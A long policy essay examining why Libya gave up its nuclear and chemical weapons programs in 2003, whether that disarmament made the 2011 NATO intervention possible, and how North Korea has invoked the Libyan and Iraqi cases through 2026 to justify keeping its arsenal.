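Salama estimates that making enough material for one bomb takes about six tonnes of uranium gas and 750 centrifuges running for a year. Libya had a third of that much gas. On that basis, its 92 L-1 centrifuges would have needed roughly eight years even if all of them had worked, and probably longer, because the L-1 is the slower design. The 10,000 L-2s on order, if complete and running, could have produced material for about 13 bombs a year, but they would have needed some 80 tonnes of gas annually, which Libya had no way to make.

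Libya also had a Soviet-built research reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium. It had about 16 kilograms of fresh fuel for the reactor, roughly half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. The United States had this fuel removed in 2004.

Libya's shortage of skilled people was as serious as its shortage of parts. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer calls the program "a series of initiatives that collapsed, one after the other" and mainly blames the weakness of the Libyan state. A foreign expert worked on centrifuges in Libya from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that ran. A uranium-processing plant bought from a Japanese company arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and the Libyans left it unassembled for years. They received their first complete L-1 centrifuges in 1997 but did not successfully test one until October 2000.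 The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or make the components of a nuclear weapon.

In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) concludes more generally that dictators who rule weak states through personal power lack the institutions to manage a nuclear weapons program, even with a lot of foreign help. If that is right, more money and time might not have saved the Libyan program.

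Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Matuq told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from the nuclear threshold. US intelligence estimated at the time that Libya could build a warhead by 2007, though later reviews judged this an overestimate of Libya's progress. Braut-Hegghammer considers the five-year figure clearly unrealistic, and other Libyan officials said that there had never been much of a program and that Libya got a lot for it. But if Gaddafi believed his son's estimate, he thought he was giving up a real prospect of a bomb. That would help explain why he wanted so much reassurance and why he later felt he had received too little in return.

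### Why Gaddafi agreed

The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs. While campaigning in 2004, Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Libya announced the decision five days after US troops captured Saddam Hussein. But Libya had revealed the most secret parts of its nuclear program before the capture, which nearly made Gaddafi back out.

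Fear of the coming war is a more plausible cause. By March 2003 the United States had about 250,000 troops in the region, and their purpose was obvious. Critics of Cheney's story often reply that Libya approached MI6 before the invasion, but Libya could already have feared an invasion by then. Salama repeats a remark that Gaddafi is said to have made to the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, that he would do whatever the Americans wanted because he had seen what happened in Iraq "and I was afraid."

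Fear alone does not seem to have been enough, though. After Baghdad fell in April 2003, Libya stalled for six months and kept importing centrifuge parts. It had reacted similarly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bush warned Gaddafi through the Algerian president that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Gaddafi did not, and Libya responded by expanding its nuclear program while helping the United States against al-Qaeda. One American official told Jentleson and Whytock that the use of force may have "accelerated" Libya's decision, and the timing does not support a much stronger claim.

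Jentleson and Whytock put more weight on sanctions and diplomacy. They argue that this kind of pressure works when those applying it ask for a change of policy rather than of government, reward each concession, and make believable threats. They find that the Reagan administration met only the last condition and failed, that its successors did somewhat better in the 1990s, and that all three conditions held from 1999 to 2003.

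Inside Libya, the economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993, army officers attempted a coup that year, and Islamist groups were fighting the government. In the mid-1990s a dispute broke out between hard-liners and officials who wanted foreign investment, and in 1998 Gaddafi sided with those who wanted investment. They needed American technology in particular, because American companies had built much of the country's oil industry.

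This explains well why Libya was offering to disarm in 1999, four years before the Iraq war. It explains the timing of the final decision less well, because the pressure was easing by then. The Security Council had suspended its sanctions in 1999, and Libya's oil revenue had risen from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2003. It also doesn't explain why Libya placed its largest nuclear order during the same years.

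Pauly argues that threats could work only once Washington had stopped seeking Gaddafi's removal and had convinced him of it. According to Pauly, Washington dropped that goal around 1998, but Gaddafi took another five years to believe it. During the talks in early 2003, he suspected a trap and worried that a confession would give the Americans a pretext for war. He told his foreign minister that they would "laugh at us and document that we have WMD."

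Pauly thinks the handling of the BBC China seizure changed Qaddafi's mind. A government looking for a pretext would have publicized it, and the British and Americans did not. Saif al-Islam later said that this had reassured his father. The British and Americans also kept the talks secret from Bolton and the Israeli government so that neither could wreck them. From October on, the Libyans admitted a little more each time the British and Americans showed how much they already knew.

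Pauly's account fits the last three months of 2003 better than rival accounts do, but the seizure may have mattered for a simpler reason. Libya had lost a shipment, its supplier's network was compromised, and it had much less left to protect. The main evidence that Gaddafi felt reassured rather than caught comes from his son, who had a strong motive to present the decision as a matter of trust. Pauly admits having less direct evidence of how Tripoli understood some of the other signals, such as the exclusion of hard-liners. Jentleson and Whytock also think that Washington dropped the goal of regime change much earlier, in 1991. If they are right, Libya held out for another 12 years, which suggests that either assurances work very slowly or something else was delaying a deal.

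If Libya's offer in May 1999 was serious, Libya was ready to disarm well before the Iraq war and before most of the reassurances Pauly describes, and the delay was largely America's choice. Pauly thinks Gaddafi was only testing what he could get, and the centrifuge orders that followed support this. Nobody can be sure, because Washington did not take up the offer.

Most likely, sanctions made Libya want a deal, the threat of force and the seizure made waiting more dangerous, and the assurances kept Gaddafi committed during the last weeks. Libya gave up its program under pressure, as those who draw the lesson from Iraq and Libya assume, but it also expected substantial benefits in return.

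### What Libya was promised and what it received

The public promises were warm and vague. On the day of the announcement, Bush said leaders who gave up such weapons would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States. Blair said Libya's actions entitled it to rejoin the international community.

The two governments went further in private. William Burns, who led the American side from 2001, told the Libyans that Washington had "no interest in regime change" and that US sanctions would end only if Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2003, Kappes delivered a message from Bush expressing a "personal desire for friendship." During the December phone call, Blair promised that both governments would respond positively if Gaddafi was explicit about what he had and determined to eliminate it.

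Early in 2003 Libya asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees, and the British and Americans replied that it had to disarm first. Braut-Hegghammer found that Libya never received the strong commitment to the regime's survival that it sought, though the negotiators signaled that they would sell it military equipment.

It is still unclear exactly what the negotiators promised and what each side thought the promises meant. William Tobey, who worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, recalled that there were no formal directives or written negotiating instructions. Few American documents are available to scholars, and nobody knows what became of most Libyan records after the 2011 war.

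In a joint letter of June 2006, Britain and Libya each promised not to threaten or use force against the other's "territorial integrity or political independence." The United States never signed anything similar. In the terms used earlier, Libya received security assurances, mostly spoken, but no guarantee. None of the promises described here addressed what would happen if Libyans revolted.

The economic and diplomatic rewards did arrive, over about two and a half years:

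- **February 2004:** The United States lifts its ban on travel to Libya.
- **April 2004:** It begins to ease its trade embargo.
- **September 2004:** It lifts most remaining sanctions and unfreezes about $1 billion in Libyan assets.
- **May 2006:** It restores full diplomatic relations.
- **June 2006:** It removes Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

Libya was partly to blame for the slow pace. In 2004 US officials disclosed evidence that Gaddafi's government had plotted the year before to assassinate the Saudi crown prince, which made it awkward to declare that Libya had given up terrorism.

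Bush and Blair wanted other governments to notice the rewards and, according to Tobey, talked explicitly about convincing them that Libya's path was a good one to follow. Many people outside government agreed. On the first anniversary of the announcement, Cirincione and Prasad held Libya up as a model for changing a regime's behavior without replacing it, and called the approach "efficient, effective and almost cost-free."

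Libya was a doubtful example of the benefits of disarmament years before NATO intervened there. In November 2004 Gaddafi said that Libya had not been properly rewarded and that its experience gave Iran and North Korea little reason to dismantle their own programs. He asked for more security guarantees and for civilian technology. Weapons sales had not gone ahead either, and Libya's requests for help with peaceful nuclear power met lingering suspicion, according to the Stimson Center. When Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, many regretted the decision to disarm. They felt cheated by the small economic gains and humiliated by talk that they had disarmed for fear of sharing Saddam's fate.

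Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's hardest considerations was the risk that, without the nuclear program, Western powers might find it easier to support a popular uprising against him. The Wilson Center essay that reports this appeared after the 2011 war and does not date the remark. If he made it during the interviews of 2005 and 2006, as seems likely, he was not speaking with hindsight, and Gaddafi had accepted the risk knowingly.

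## Libya, 2011: whether disarmament made the overthrow possible

The uprising that Gaddafi had worried about began with protests in Benghazi, Libya's second-largest city, on 15 February 2011, weeks after similar revolts started in Tunisia and Egypt. Gaddafi ordered his army to attack the protesters, according to *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016), which also says that some of the most lurid reports from those weeks deserve skepticism. Rebels seized arms depots and took much of the east. By mid-March, Gaddafi's forces had retaken several towns and were closing in on Benghazi.

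### From protecting civilians to removing Gaddafi

On 17 March the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. It allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Supporters stressed that protecting civilians was the only objective. The meeting record, the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011), suggests that others already had doubts. Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what the limits would be. Germany abstained because it feared a long war, but its ambassador said Gaddafi and his associates had to give up power immediately.

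American, British and French forces began their attacks on 19 March. Three days later Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, said of Muammar Qaddafi that "our ultimate goal is to see him step down," but added that the United States would pursue that goal through other kinds of pressure. The American general in charge had just said that he had no orders to seek regime change.

By April it was becoming hard to separate protecting civilians from removing Gaddafi. In *Joint article on Libya*, Prime Minister Cameron and Presidents Obama and Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations for as long as he was in power. Lord Richards, who headed Britain's armed forces at the time, later told a parliamentary committee that one aim had "morphed almost ineluctably into the other", and that people had realized that protecting civilians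 almost certainly meant confronting the regime (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence*).

Rebels took Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled his hometown of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

The rebels would probably have lost without NATO, which makes this a case of regime change. France's foreign minister told the Security Council that there might be only hours left to act, and Cameron and colleagues credited the air strikes with stopping the advance on Benghazi. They were defending their own decision, but some of the war's critics agreed with them on this point. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear lesson from Libya*, Tad Daley, who campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, called it inconceivable that the rebels could have come close to winning without the air assault. The remaining question is whether NATO would have intervened if Gaddafi had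 kept his nuclear program.

### What Libya could have had by 2011

Few people would dispute Braut-Hegghammer's view that states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a Libya with nuclear weapons. But keeping the program in 2003 would not necessarily have produced a weapon by 2011. Britain and the United States already knew about Libya's centrifuge purchases, and Pakistan put A. Q. Khan under house arrest early in 2004. If Gaddafi had refused the deal, he would have lost his main supplier, remained under US sanctions and faced two governments that had just invaded Iraq. How far his scientists could have got in the next seven years is guesswork, but it is possible to sketch slow, middle and fast cases.

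If Libya had kept its weapons program, it would most likely have had centrifuges but no bomb by 2011, given the program's three decades of failure. Libya had only a third of the uranium gas needed for one bomb, so finishing all of its older centrifuges and keeping them running would not have been enough.

An unfinished nuclear program would have given NATO more sites to bomb and little reason to stay away. It might also have provoked an attack before 2011. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Libya was no better able to retaliate than Syria. Gaddafi lost no protection by disarming, and he gained seven years of better relations with the countries most likely to attack him.

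The middle case depends on the reactor fuel that the United States removed in 2004, which was about half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. If Libya had kept the fuel and enriched its gas, it would have had about five-sixths of that amount, half from the fuel and a third from the gas. The IAEA sets its threshold cautiously, and a skilled designer can build a bomb with less. Libya had few skilled designers, but it had the weapon design from Khan's network. Outsiders could not have ruled out a crude bomb. Iraq had tried to make a bomb from reactor fuel in its crash program of 1990.

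This kind of uncertainty might have been enough to affect the decision. In March 2011, an unnamed South Korean told the New York Times that if North Korea collapsed, its leaders would threaten to use their weapons, and "even if they are bluffing, it's going to change the entire strategy" (quoted in Snyder 2011, *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea*).

Libya might have swayed the Security Council by bluffing about having a bomb. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and Resolution 1973 received ten. China said it had let the resolution pass because of the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union. If fear of a Libyan bomb had led two of the ten supporters, or the Arab League, to withdraw their support, the air campaign would have had no UN authority. Some governments might have gone ahead anyway, but arguing about it would have taken time, and even a week's delay might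 have allowed Gaddafi's army to take Benghazi.

The same doubt could also have drawn outsiders in, because bomb material in a country sliding into civil war would have given the United States a reason to send troops to seize it. The middle case is therefore the hardest to judge. Doubt would probably have slowed the intervention and reduced support for it, which could have saved Gaddafi, but it might also have led to a raid on his nuclear sites that was more dangerous to him than a no-fly zone.

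In the fast case, Libya has a few finished weapons. Daley argued that the ability to destroy an American base in Italy, or a carrier group off southern France, "almost certainly would have dissuaded" the governments that attacked. The base is a reasonable example, because Libya's Scud-C missiles could have reached the US air station in Sicily if Libya had kept them and built a light enough warhead. Southern France was well out of range.

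Daley is probably right about the effect of a nuclear threat. Carrying it out would have been suicidal, but Gaddafi was facing death anyway, and the countries attacking him had much less at stake. Toner told reporters that the United States "didn't ask for this current role." Governments unwilling to commit ground troops would hardly have accepted even a small risk of losing a base to a nuclear strike. Nuclear weapons would not have prevented the revolt, and Gaddafi could not have used one on Benghazi without destroying a city he wanted to recover. But his army was already winning when the air strikes began, so he needed the weapons only to keep foreign aircraft away.

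The fast case would have required Libya to obtain the missing centrifuge rotors, learn to make uranium gas and train people to run the plants, all while the United States and Israel watched without intervening. The physical evidence makes the fast case very unlikely, although Saif al-Islam's five-year estimate would make it plausible.

Disarmament therefore probably made the 2011 intervention easier, mainly by removing material that could have caused doubt. It is much less likely to have deprived Gaddafi of a working deterrent.

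### Why the leftover mustard agent deterred nobody

Chemical weapons were the only kind of WMD Libya still had when the war began. In November 2011, inspectors returned to the storage depot at Ruwagha, in the desert hundreds of kilometers from Tripoli, and found that all of the remaining stockpile was still there. Based on figures in OPCW (2011), it consisted of about 11 tonnes of mustard agent and 840 tonnes of the chemicals used to make such weapons. Libya is therefore a partial test of whether keeping banned weapons protects a government from attack.

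The mustard agent gave Gaddafi no visible protection. Libya had no declared means of delivering it, because it had crushed its empty chemical bombs with bulldozers in 2004. The agent was in bulk containers, and loading it into new munitions during a civil war would have been slow and dangerous. It was also of little use against the coalition, which was attacking mostly from the air and from ships, because mustard blisters the skin and lungs of people on the ground.

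Gaddafi also had the filled shells and bombs that his government had hidden from inspectors. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* describes finds at two sites, including delivery systems more advanced than those Libya had declared. The hidden weapons would have been more useful to him than the bulk agent, but they could not deter opponents who did not know about them. Revealing them would have meant admitting that he had cheated on the 2003 agreement, when his opponents were looking for reasons to go further.

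Libyan rebels and civilians were most exposed to the mustard agent, and for them it was an argument for intervention. The Hindu reported that David Owen, a former British foreign secretary, had warned on BBC radio that Gaddafi "could unleash either chemical or biological weapons," and that the OPCW thought chemical attacks unlikely because the bombs were gone. Gaddafi's threat of terrorism was also an argument for intervention. Cameron and colleagues wrote that he had promised terrorist attacks on civilian ships and airliners, and gave this as a reason he could not stay.

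Libya's mustard agent deterred no one. This supports the slow case, since it suggests that dangerous material without a usable weapon does not keep attackers away. It is weak evidence about the fast case, because a nuclear warhead on a missile would have threatened the attacking countries themselves, which the mustard agent never did.

### Whether a promise was broken

At a State Department briefing on 22 March 2011, reporters asked Mark C. Toner about North Korea's claim that the West had tricked Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Toner said that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection with them renouncing their nuclear program and nuclear weapons." He said Gaddafi had turned his weapons on his own people and vowed to show no mercy to Benghazi, and the world had acted to stop a massacre. One reporter pointed out that if Gaddafi still had the weapons Libya had renounced, "it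 would be a little bit more difficult for you guys to be bombing" (ENEWSPF, *State Department Briefing by Mark C. Toner, March 22, 2011*, 2011).

Toner meant that disarmament was not the motive for the attack, while the reporter meant that it had made the attack less risky. The evidence supports Toner on motive. The attack came more than seven years after the deal, and the United States had spent much of that time lifting sanctions and restoring relations, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were planning an invasion. But Toner came close to conceding the reporter's point when he said it was a good thing that Libya had given up its weapons, because otherwise "God help us." Asked whether he could pledge that the United States would not attack a disarmed North Korea, he replied, "I'm not going to go there."

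If Gaddafi's violence caused the war, a disarmed government could stay safe by not attacking its own people. Some scholars, including Alan Kuperman, doubt that a massacre was coming in Benghazi. *Don't Blame NATO for Libya*, a reply in The National Interest, objects that such doubts rest on trusting a dictator's promises of mercy, when he had also promised to hunt down rebels house by house. The scale of the violence already under way is enough to explain why governments considered intervening, whatever would have happened in Benghazi.

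But violence did not always lead to intervention. At the same briefing, reporters asked about Yemen, where an attack on demonstrators had just caused a wave of resignations and defections. Toner condemned the killings but would not say that Yemen's president had lost the authority to lead, and called for dialogue. He gave a similar answer about Bahrain. Neither Yemen nor Bahrain had nuclear weapons, and the United States was working with Yemen against al-Qaeda. Whether a government faced air strikes seems to have depended on its foreign support as well as its conduct. Gaddafi had very little foreign support left, and even the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone against him.

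Gaddafi's family saw the war as a betrayal. In a July 2011 interview with Russian television, his son Saif al-Islam Gaddafi (2011) said that many countries, including Iran and North Korea, had told Libya it was a mistake to stop developing long-range missiles and befriend the West. In a passage that the Stimson Center quotes, he called the war "a good lesson for anybody." He also complained that Western governments "change their mind" overnight and start bombing.

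Other evidence from the Libyan side supports this account less well. Ahmad Qadhaf al-Dam, Gaddafi's cousin and a former intelligence official, said in a television interview that the 2003 deal was "a smart maneuver" that gave the West "a little information" in return for an end to sanctions (summarized in MEMRI, *Former Libyan Intelligence Official Ahmad Qadhaf Al-Dam*, 2016). Al-Dam may have been boasting, since Libya gave up far more than information. But the hidden mustard munitions show that Libya did not fully keep its side of the bargain either.

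Before the war, Gaddafi complained that Libya had been poorly rewarded for disarming. He was still complaining in April 2010, when he told an American audience that Libya "has not been compensated for its good deed," as Hwang recalled in *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*. Five years earlier, South Korea's foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, had asked him to persuade North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, to disarm.

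Whether anyone broke a promise to Libya depends on the promise. American negotiators had told Libya that Washington had no interest in regime change, which was true at the time but did not bind later presidents. Britain's position is more awkward because in 2006 it had promised in writing not to use force against Libya's political independence. It could answer that the Security Council had authorized the force, but the Council had done so to protect civilians, and this defense became much weaker once the campaign could end only with Gaddafi's departure. France, which introduced the 2011 resolution, had no part in the 2003 bargain.

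The overthrow seems closer to the commitment problem than to a betrayal planned in 2003. By 2011 Bush and Blair had left office, and their successors faced a crisis that the promises had never covered, in a country that could no longer do much to stop them. For another government thinking about disarming, this is hardly more comforting than a deliberate trap. A careful government might detect bad faith beforehand, but however careful Gaddafi was in 2003, he could not have known what Cameron and Sarkozy would do in 2011.

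### What American officials thought other governments had learned

Six years after Toner's briefing, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described the effect on other governments much as North Korea would have. At a conference in Colorado on 21 July 2017, Coats said Kim Jong Un was unusual but "not crazy," wanted his regime and country to survive, and had watched how much leverage nuclear weapons gave the countries that had them. According to the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *At the Helm of the Intelligence Community* (2017), Coats then spoke of "the lessons that we learned out of Libya giving up its nukes" and of Ukraine doing the same. He said the lesson was "unfortunately if you had nukes, never give them up" and "If you don't have them, get them." Coats added that many nations were now thinking about how to get them, North Korea most persistently.

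Many people know Coats's remark from The Intercept (2017), which replaced his reference to Ukraine with an ellipsis, so the lesson appears to come from Libya alone. In May he had already told the Senate Armed Services Committee much the same thing, again citing both countries, and had said that nuclear weapons deter others "who may want to interfere in your country" (Washington Examiner's *Dan Coats* (2017)).

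Coats was describing a conclusion that he believed other governments had drawn, and his "unfortunately" suggests that he regretted it. His remarks are good evidence that American intelligence took the lesson seriously, but not that the lesson is correct, since Libya never had "nukes" to give up. They also don't show how much Libya's fate changed anyone's plans. The only country Coats named as seeking the weapons was North Korea, which had tested its first bomb more than four years before NATO went to war in Libya.

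## North Korea: how the lesson has been stated and used since 2003

North Korea drew its first lesson from Iraq less than two weeks into the war there. On 29 March 2003, the ruling party's newspaper, Rodong Sinmun, wrote that the country "would have already met the same miserable fate" as Iraq if it had accepted inspection and disarmament. Dawn's *Pyongyang snubs UN inspectors’ role* (2003) pointed out that the Bush administration had wanted North Korea to learn a different lesson.

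Officials have made versions of this claim ever since. Who was speaking matters because a state media commentary commits the government to less than a Foreign Ministry statement does, and a speech by the leader commits it to the most. The claim has also changed, from a warning mainly against inspections in 2003 to one against trusting American promises in 2011 and against weakness of any kind by 2026.

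### Iraq and Libya, 2003–2016

On 6 April 2003, a North Korean Foreign Ministry spokesman said the Iraq war had proved that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could keep the United States from attacking, according to VOA's *North Korea Warns UN Security Council Not to Consider Sanctions* (2003). Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 11 April, 2003* (2003) quotes the central claim, that disarming through inspection "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it." The ministry added that even a nonaggression treaty with the United States, which North Korea had been calling for since the previous October, would not help.

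Taken literally, this meant that no American promise could make disarming safe, which ruled out any deal. But the ministry softened its position within a week. On 12 April its spokesman said that if Washington changed its Korea policy, North Korea would "not stick to any particular dialogue format" (reproduced in Acronym Institute 2003).

North Korean state media repeated the argument on the first anniversary of the invasion. KCNA's *Increased Defence Capability Called for* (2004) carried a commentary from the government newspaper, Minju Joson, which called the Iraq war "a serious lesson" and said the United States had picked Iraq as a target long before. Libya had announced its disarmament three months earlier.

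On 22 March 2011, three days after the first air strikes on Libya, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson used almost the same phrase about that war. The spokesperson called the 2003 disarmament deal "a mode of aggression" in which the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with "sweet words" about security and better relations, and had then "swallowed it up by force." The fullest English text is the long quotation in *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense* (Griswold, 2011), an article in a sympathetic American newspaper.

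This is a claim about motive as well as risk. It assumes that Washington planned the attack when it made the deal, which the evidence does not support. The passages Griswold quotes also leave out the revolt against Gaddafi, so Libya appears to have fallen entirely to foreigners.

After its third nuclear test, in February 2013, North Korea again warned of the "tragic consequences" of abandoning a half-finished nuclear program (Ditz, *North Korea*). A North Korean commentary on 8 January 2016, two days after the fourth test, named both Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi. It called nuclear deterrence the "strongest treasured sword" against outside aggression (BBC, *The Saddam factor in North Korea's nuclear strategy*) and said "jungle law" governed international relations (Libyan Express, *N-Korean H-bomb test cites Libya, Iraq status quo as justification examples*).

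In the commentary, KCNA blamed both men for giving up their nuclear programs "of their own accord." That phrase is a strange description of Iraq, which disarmed on the orders of the Security Council after losing a war. It is also hard to reconcile with KCNA's complaint that both leaders had yielded to Western pressure. This version of the lesson names the two leaders most plainly, but it carries less authority than the ministry's statements of 2003 and 2011 because KCNA published it as a commentary.

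### The "Libya model" dispute of 2018

In 2018 the lesson nearly prevented the first summit between an American president and a North Korean leader, as *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* (Davenport and Atlas 2018) describes. In late April John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, told CBS that the administration was "looking at the Libya model." He meant the 2003 deal, in which Libya gave up its weapons programs quickly and received its rewards afterward.

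Kim Kye Gwan, North Korea's first vice foreign minister, replied on 16 May in a statement under his own name. He accused the Americans of trying to impose on his country "the destiny of Libya or Iraq," according to the text in BBC's *North Korea*. He objected to "abandoning nuclear weapons first, compensating afterwards" and called it absurd to compare a nuclear weapons state with Libya, whose program had been at an early stage. He also threatened to reconsider the summit if the Americans insisted on "unilateral nuclear abandonment," according to the official translation published by the Korea Policy Institute (2018).

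Trump tried to ease the tension but made it worse. On 17 May he said of Libya that "we decimated that country," apparently thinking of the 2011 war rather than the 2003 deal. He told reporters that Kim Jong Un would stay in power if he reached an agreement, but that North Korea would meet Libya's fate "if we don't make a deal." This had the history backwards, since Gaddafi had made a deal. Four days later Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning on Fox News and, when asked whether it was a threat, replied, "I think it's more of a fact."

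On 24 May Choe Son Hui, a vice foreign minister, called Pence's remarks "ignorant and stupid" and said Washington would decide whether the two countries met in a meeting room or in a "nuclear-to-nuclear showdown." The same day, North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site, as it had promised. Trump cancelled the summit hours later. Kim Kye Gwan then said that North Korea would talk "at any time" and that its earlier statements had been "just a reaction" to American remarks. Planning resumed within a day, and the leaders met in Singapore on 12 June.

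The episode is a clear example of the assurance dilemma. Bolton's proposal could work only if Kim believed he would be safe after disarming, but Pence tried to add pressure by reminding him how Gaddafi had died. Although the threat might have made sense on its own, it undermined the Libyan example, which was meant to reassure Kim.

North Korea attacked Bolton and Pence but did not publicly answer Trump, who had said much the same thing as Pence and whom it wanted at the summit. The anger may have been real, but officials directed it where it would do the least damage to the meeting.

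### From the 2022 law to the war with Iran

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, passed a law on the use of nuclear weapons. If an attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately." An enemy therefore could not count on escaping retaliation by killing Kim Jong Un first. Kim told the assembly that the United States ultimately wanted to bring down his government by getting it to give up its weapons, and that he would never bargain them away.

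The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it thinks an attack on its leadership or nuclear forces is imminent. Its earlier promises were more restrained. Kurata's *Formation and Evolution of Kim Jong Un’s “Nuclear Doctrine”* reports that before the first test in 2006, the Foreign Ministry said the country would "never use nuclear weapons first." By January 2016 the government was making that promise conditional on hostile forces respecting its sovereignty.

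North Korea responded fairly mildly when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, answering a question from KCNA, denounced the attack as a violation of the UN Charter and of Iran's territorial integrity. The ministry again responded through a spokesperson's answer to KCNA in January 2026, after an American raid captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. 38 North's *North Korea Steps Up Anti-US Rhetoric in Initial Response to Strikes* compares these statements and describes the one on Venezuela as stronger and more emotional.

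The summary report of the ruling party's Ninth Congress, held in February, ranks far above a spokesperson's answer. It stated the lesson without naming a country. It said a strong state "can survive and develop under any conditions," while a weak one suffers sanctions and aggression and finally loses "sovereignty and territory." The report called arming oneself with "such powerful force as nuclear weapons" the only means of ending imperialist aggression. It also brought back the phrase "jungle law" from 2016.

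On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, North Korea's Foreign Ministry issued a spokesperson's press statement, which ranks one level above the answers it had given about the earlier strikes and Venezuela. The spokesperson called the attack "a sure logical result" of America's "hegemonic and rogue nature," and warned that countries would "pay dear price" if they failed to resist tyranny with enough force.

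Later that month, Kim himself told parliament that "the present situation clearly proves" North Korea had been right to reject American pressure and "sweet talk," CNN reported from the speech state media published on 24 March. The wording resembles the "sweet words" of the 2011 statement on Libya. According to Kapoor, Kim also said current events taught "what the true guarantee of a state's existence and peace is."

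The original lesson was that giving up weapons makes a government less safe. Iran and Venezuela do not fit this lesson well, because neither had a nuclear weapon to surrender. By 2026 North Korea was in effect arguing that governments without nuclear weapons are in danger, which is easier to defend.

At a party plenum from 20 to 22 June, Kim blamed the United States for bloodshed in Europe and the Middle East. KCNA's account called expanding the nuclear forces "the most correct and unique way" to cope with such a world, as AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026) reported. Other officials made similar statements before and after the plenum, usually in reply to foreign calls for disarmament:

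- **7 June:** Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, calls nuclear status a "line of no retreat," according to The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says Pyongyang's nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026).
- **14 June:** After a meeting of American, Japanese and South Korean officials, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson calls denuclearization "an irreversibly finalised matter," in a statement covered by AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026).
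- **18 June:** Kim Yo Jong answers the G7 group of rich democracies, as South China Morning Post's *North Korea warns of ‘disaster’* (2026) reports.
- **27 July:** Kim Yo Jong rejects a similar call from an Asian security forum, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister rebuffs ARF denuclearization call* (2026).
- **17 September:** AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim Yo-jong denounces IAEA's meeting on denuclearisation* (2026) quotes her dismissing the agency's discussion as "familiar silly talk."
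- **24 September:** Choe Son Hui, now foreign minister, says North Korea is "unchanged in its will to keep nuclear weapons forever," as reported by Hou (2026), in *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*.
- **2 November:** A senior munitions official attacks American and South Korean military exercises. North Korea had been accusing the allies of rehearsing nuclear strikes, according to Chung (2026), in *North Korea slams US-ROK drills, accusing allies of rehearsing nuclear use*.

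North Korea's arsenal has grown along with its rhetoric. In 2018 Davenport and Atlas put the number of warheads at 10 to 20. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that publishes yearly estimates, says North Korea has possibly assembled around 60. SIPRI thinks the country has enough material for at least 30 more and is speeding up production.

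These figures are uncertain because international inspectors have not worked in the country since April 2009. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung said in January that North Korea makes enough material for up to 20 weapons a year (Croucher, 2026, *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man*).

### Whether the lesson is a cause or a justification

North Korea's nuclear program predates the invasion of Iraq, so the lesson cannot be why it began. The reactor at Yongbyon, which produces plutonium, began running in 1986. By April 1994 the Foreign Ministry was protesting against an "unreasonable additional inspection" in its *Statement of the Spokesman for the DPRK Foreign Ministry* (1994), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated. On 10 January 2003, more than two months before the invasion, North Korea declared its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation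 Treaty, according to the Acronym Institute's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003).

North Korea already had the bomb when NATO attacked Libya in March 2011. It first tested one in October 2006, when Gaddafi had just received his main diplomatic rewards for disarming. By the time of the attack, it had tested a second and disclosed an apparently working uranium enrichment plant, as the Deccan Herald noted that month. It had also rejected the Libya model while the model still looked like a success and, according to Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, had advised Libya against it.

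North Korean leaders often give reasons other than Iraq and Libya for distrusting the United States. In its account of the country's withdrawal from the NPT, translated in FAS's *KCNA 'Detailed Report' Explains NPT Withdrawal*, KCNA cites promises that the United States and South Korea had made "verbally" in 1992. Kim said in a July 2020 speech that the country had developed nuclear weapons so that the suffering of the Korean War "will never be repeated," according to Janes' *North Korea's leader says nuclear deterrence will ‘guarantee' national security*.

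Kim and his officials may still believe the lesson. They could have held the belief for years before events seemed to confirm it. If they already thought an attack was 90 percent likely once they disarmed, events in Libya could not have raised that estimate by much. Those events could still have made them more certain, or made it harder for anyone in the government to argue otherwise.

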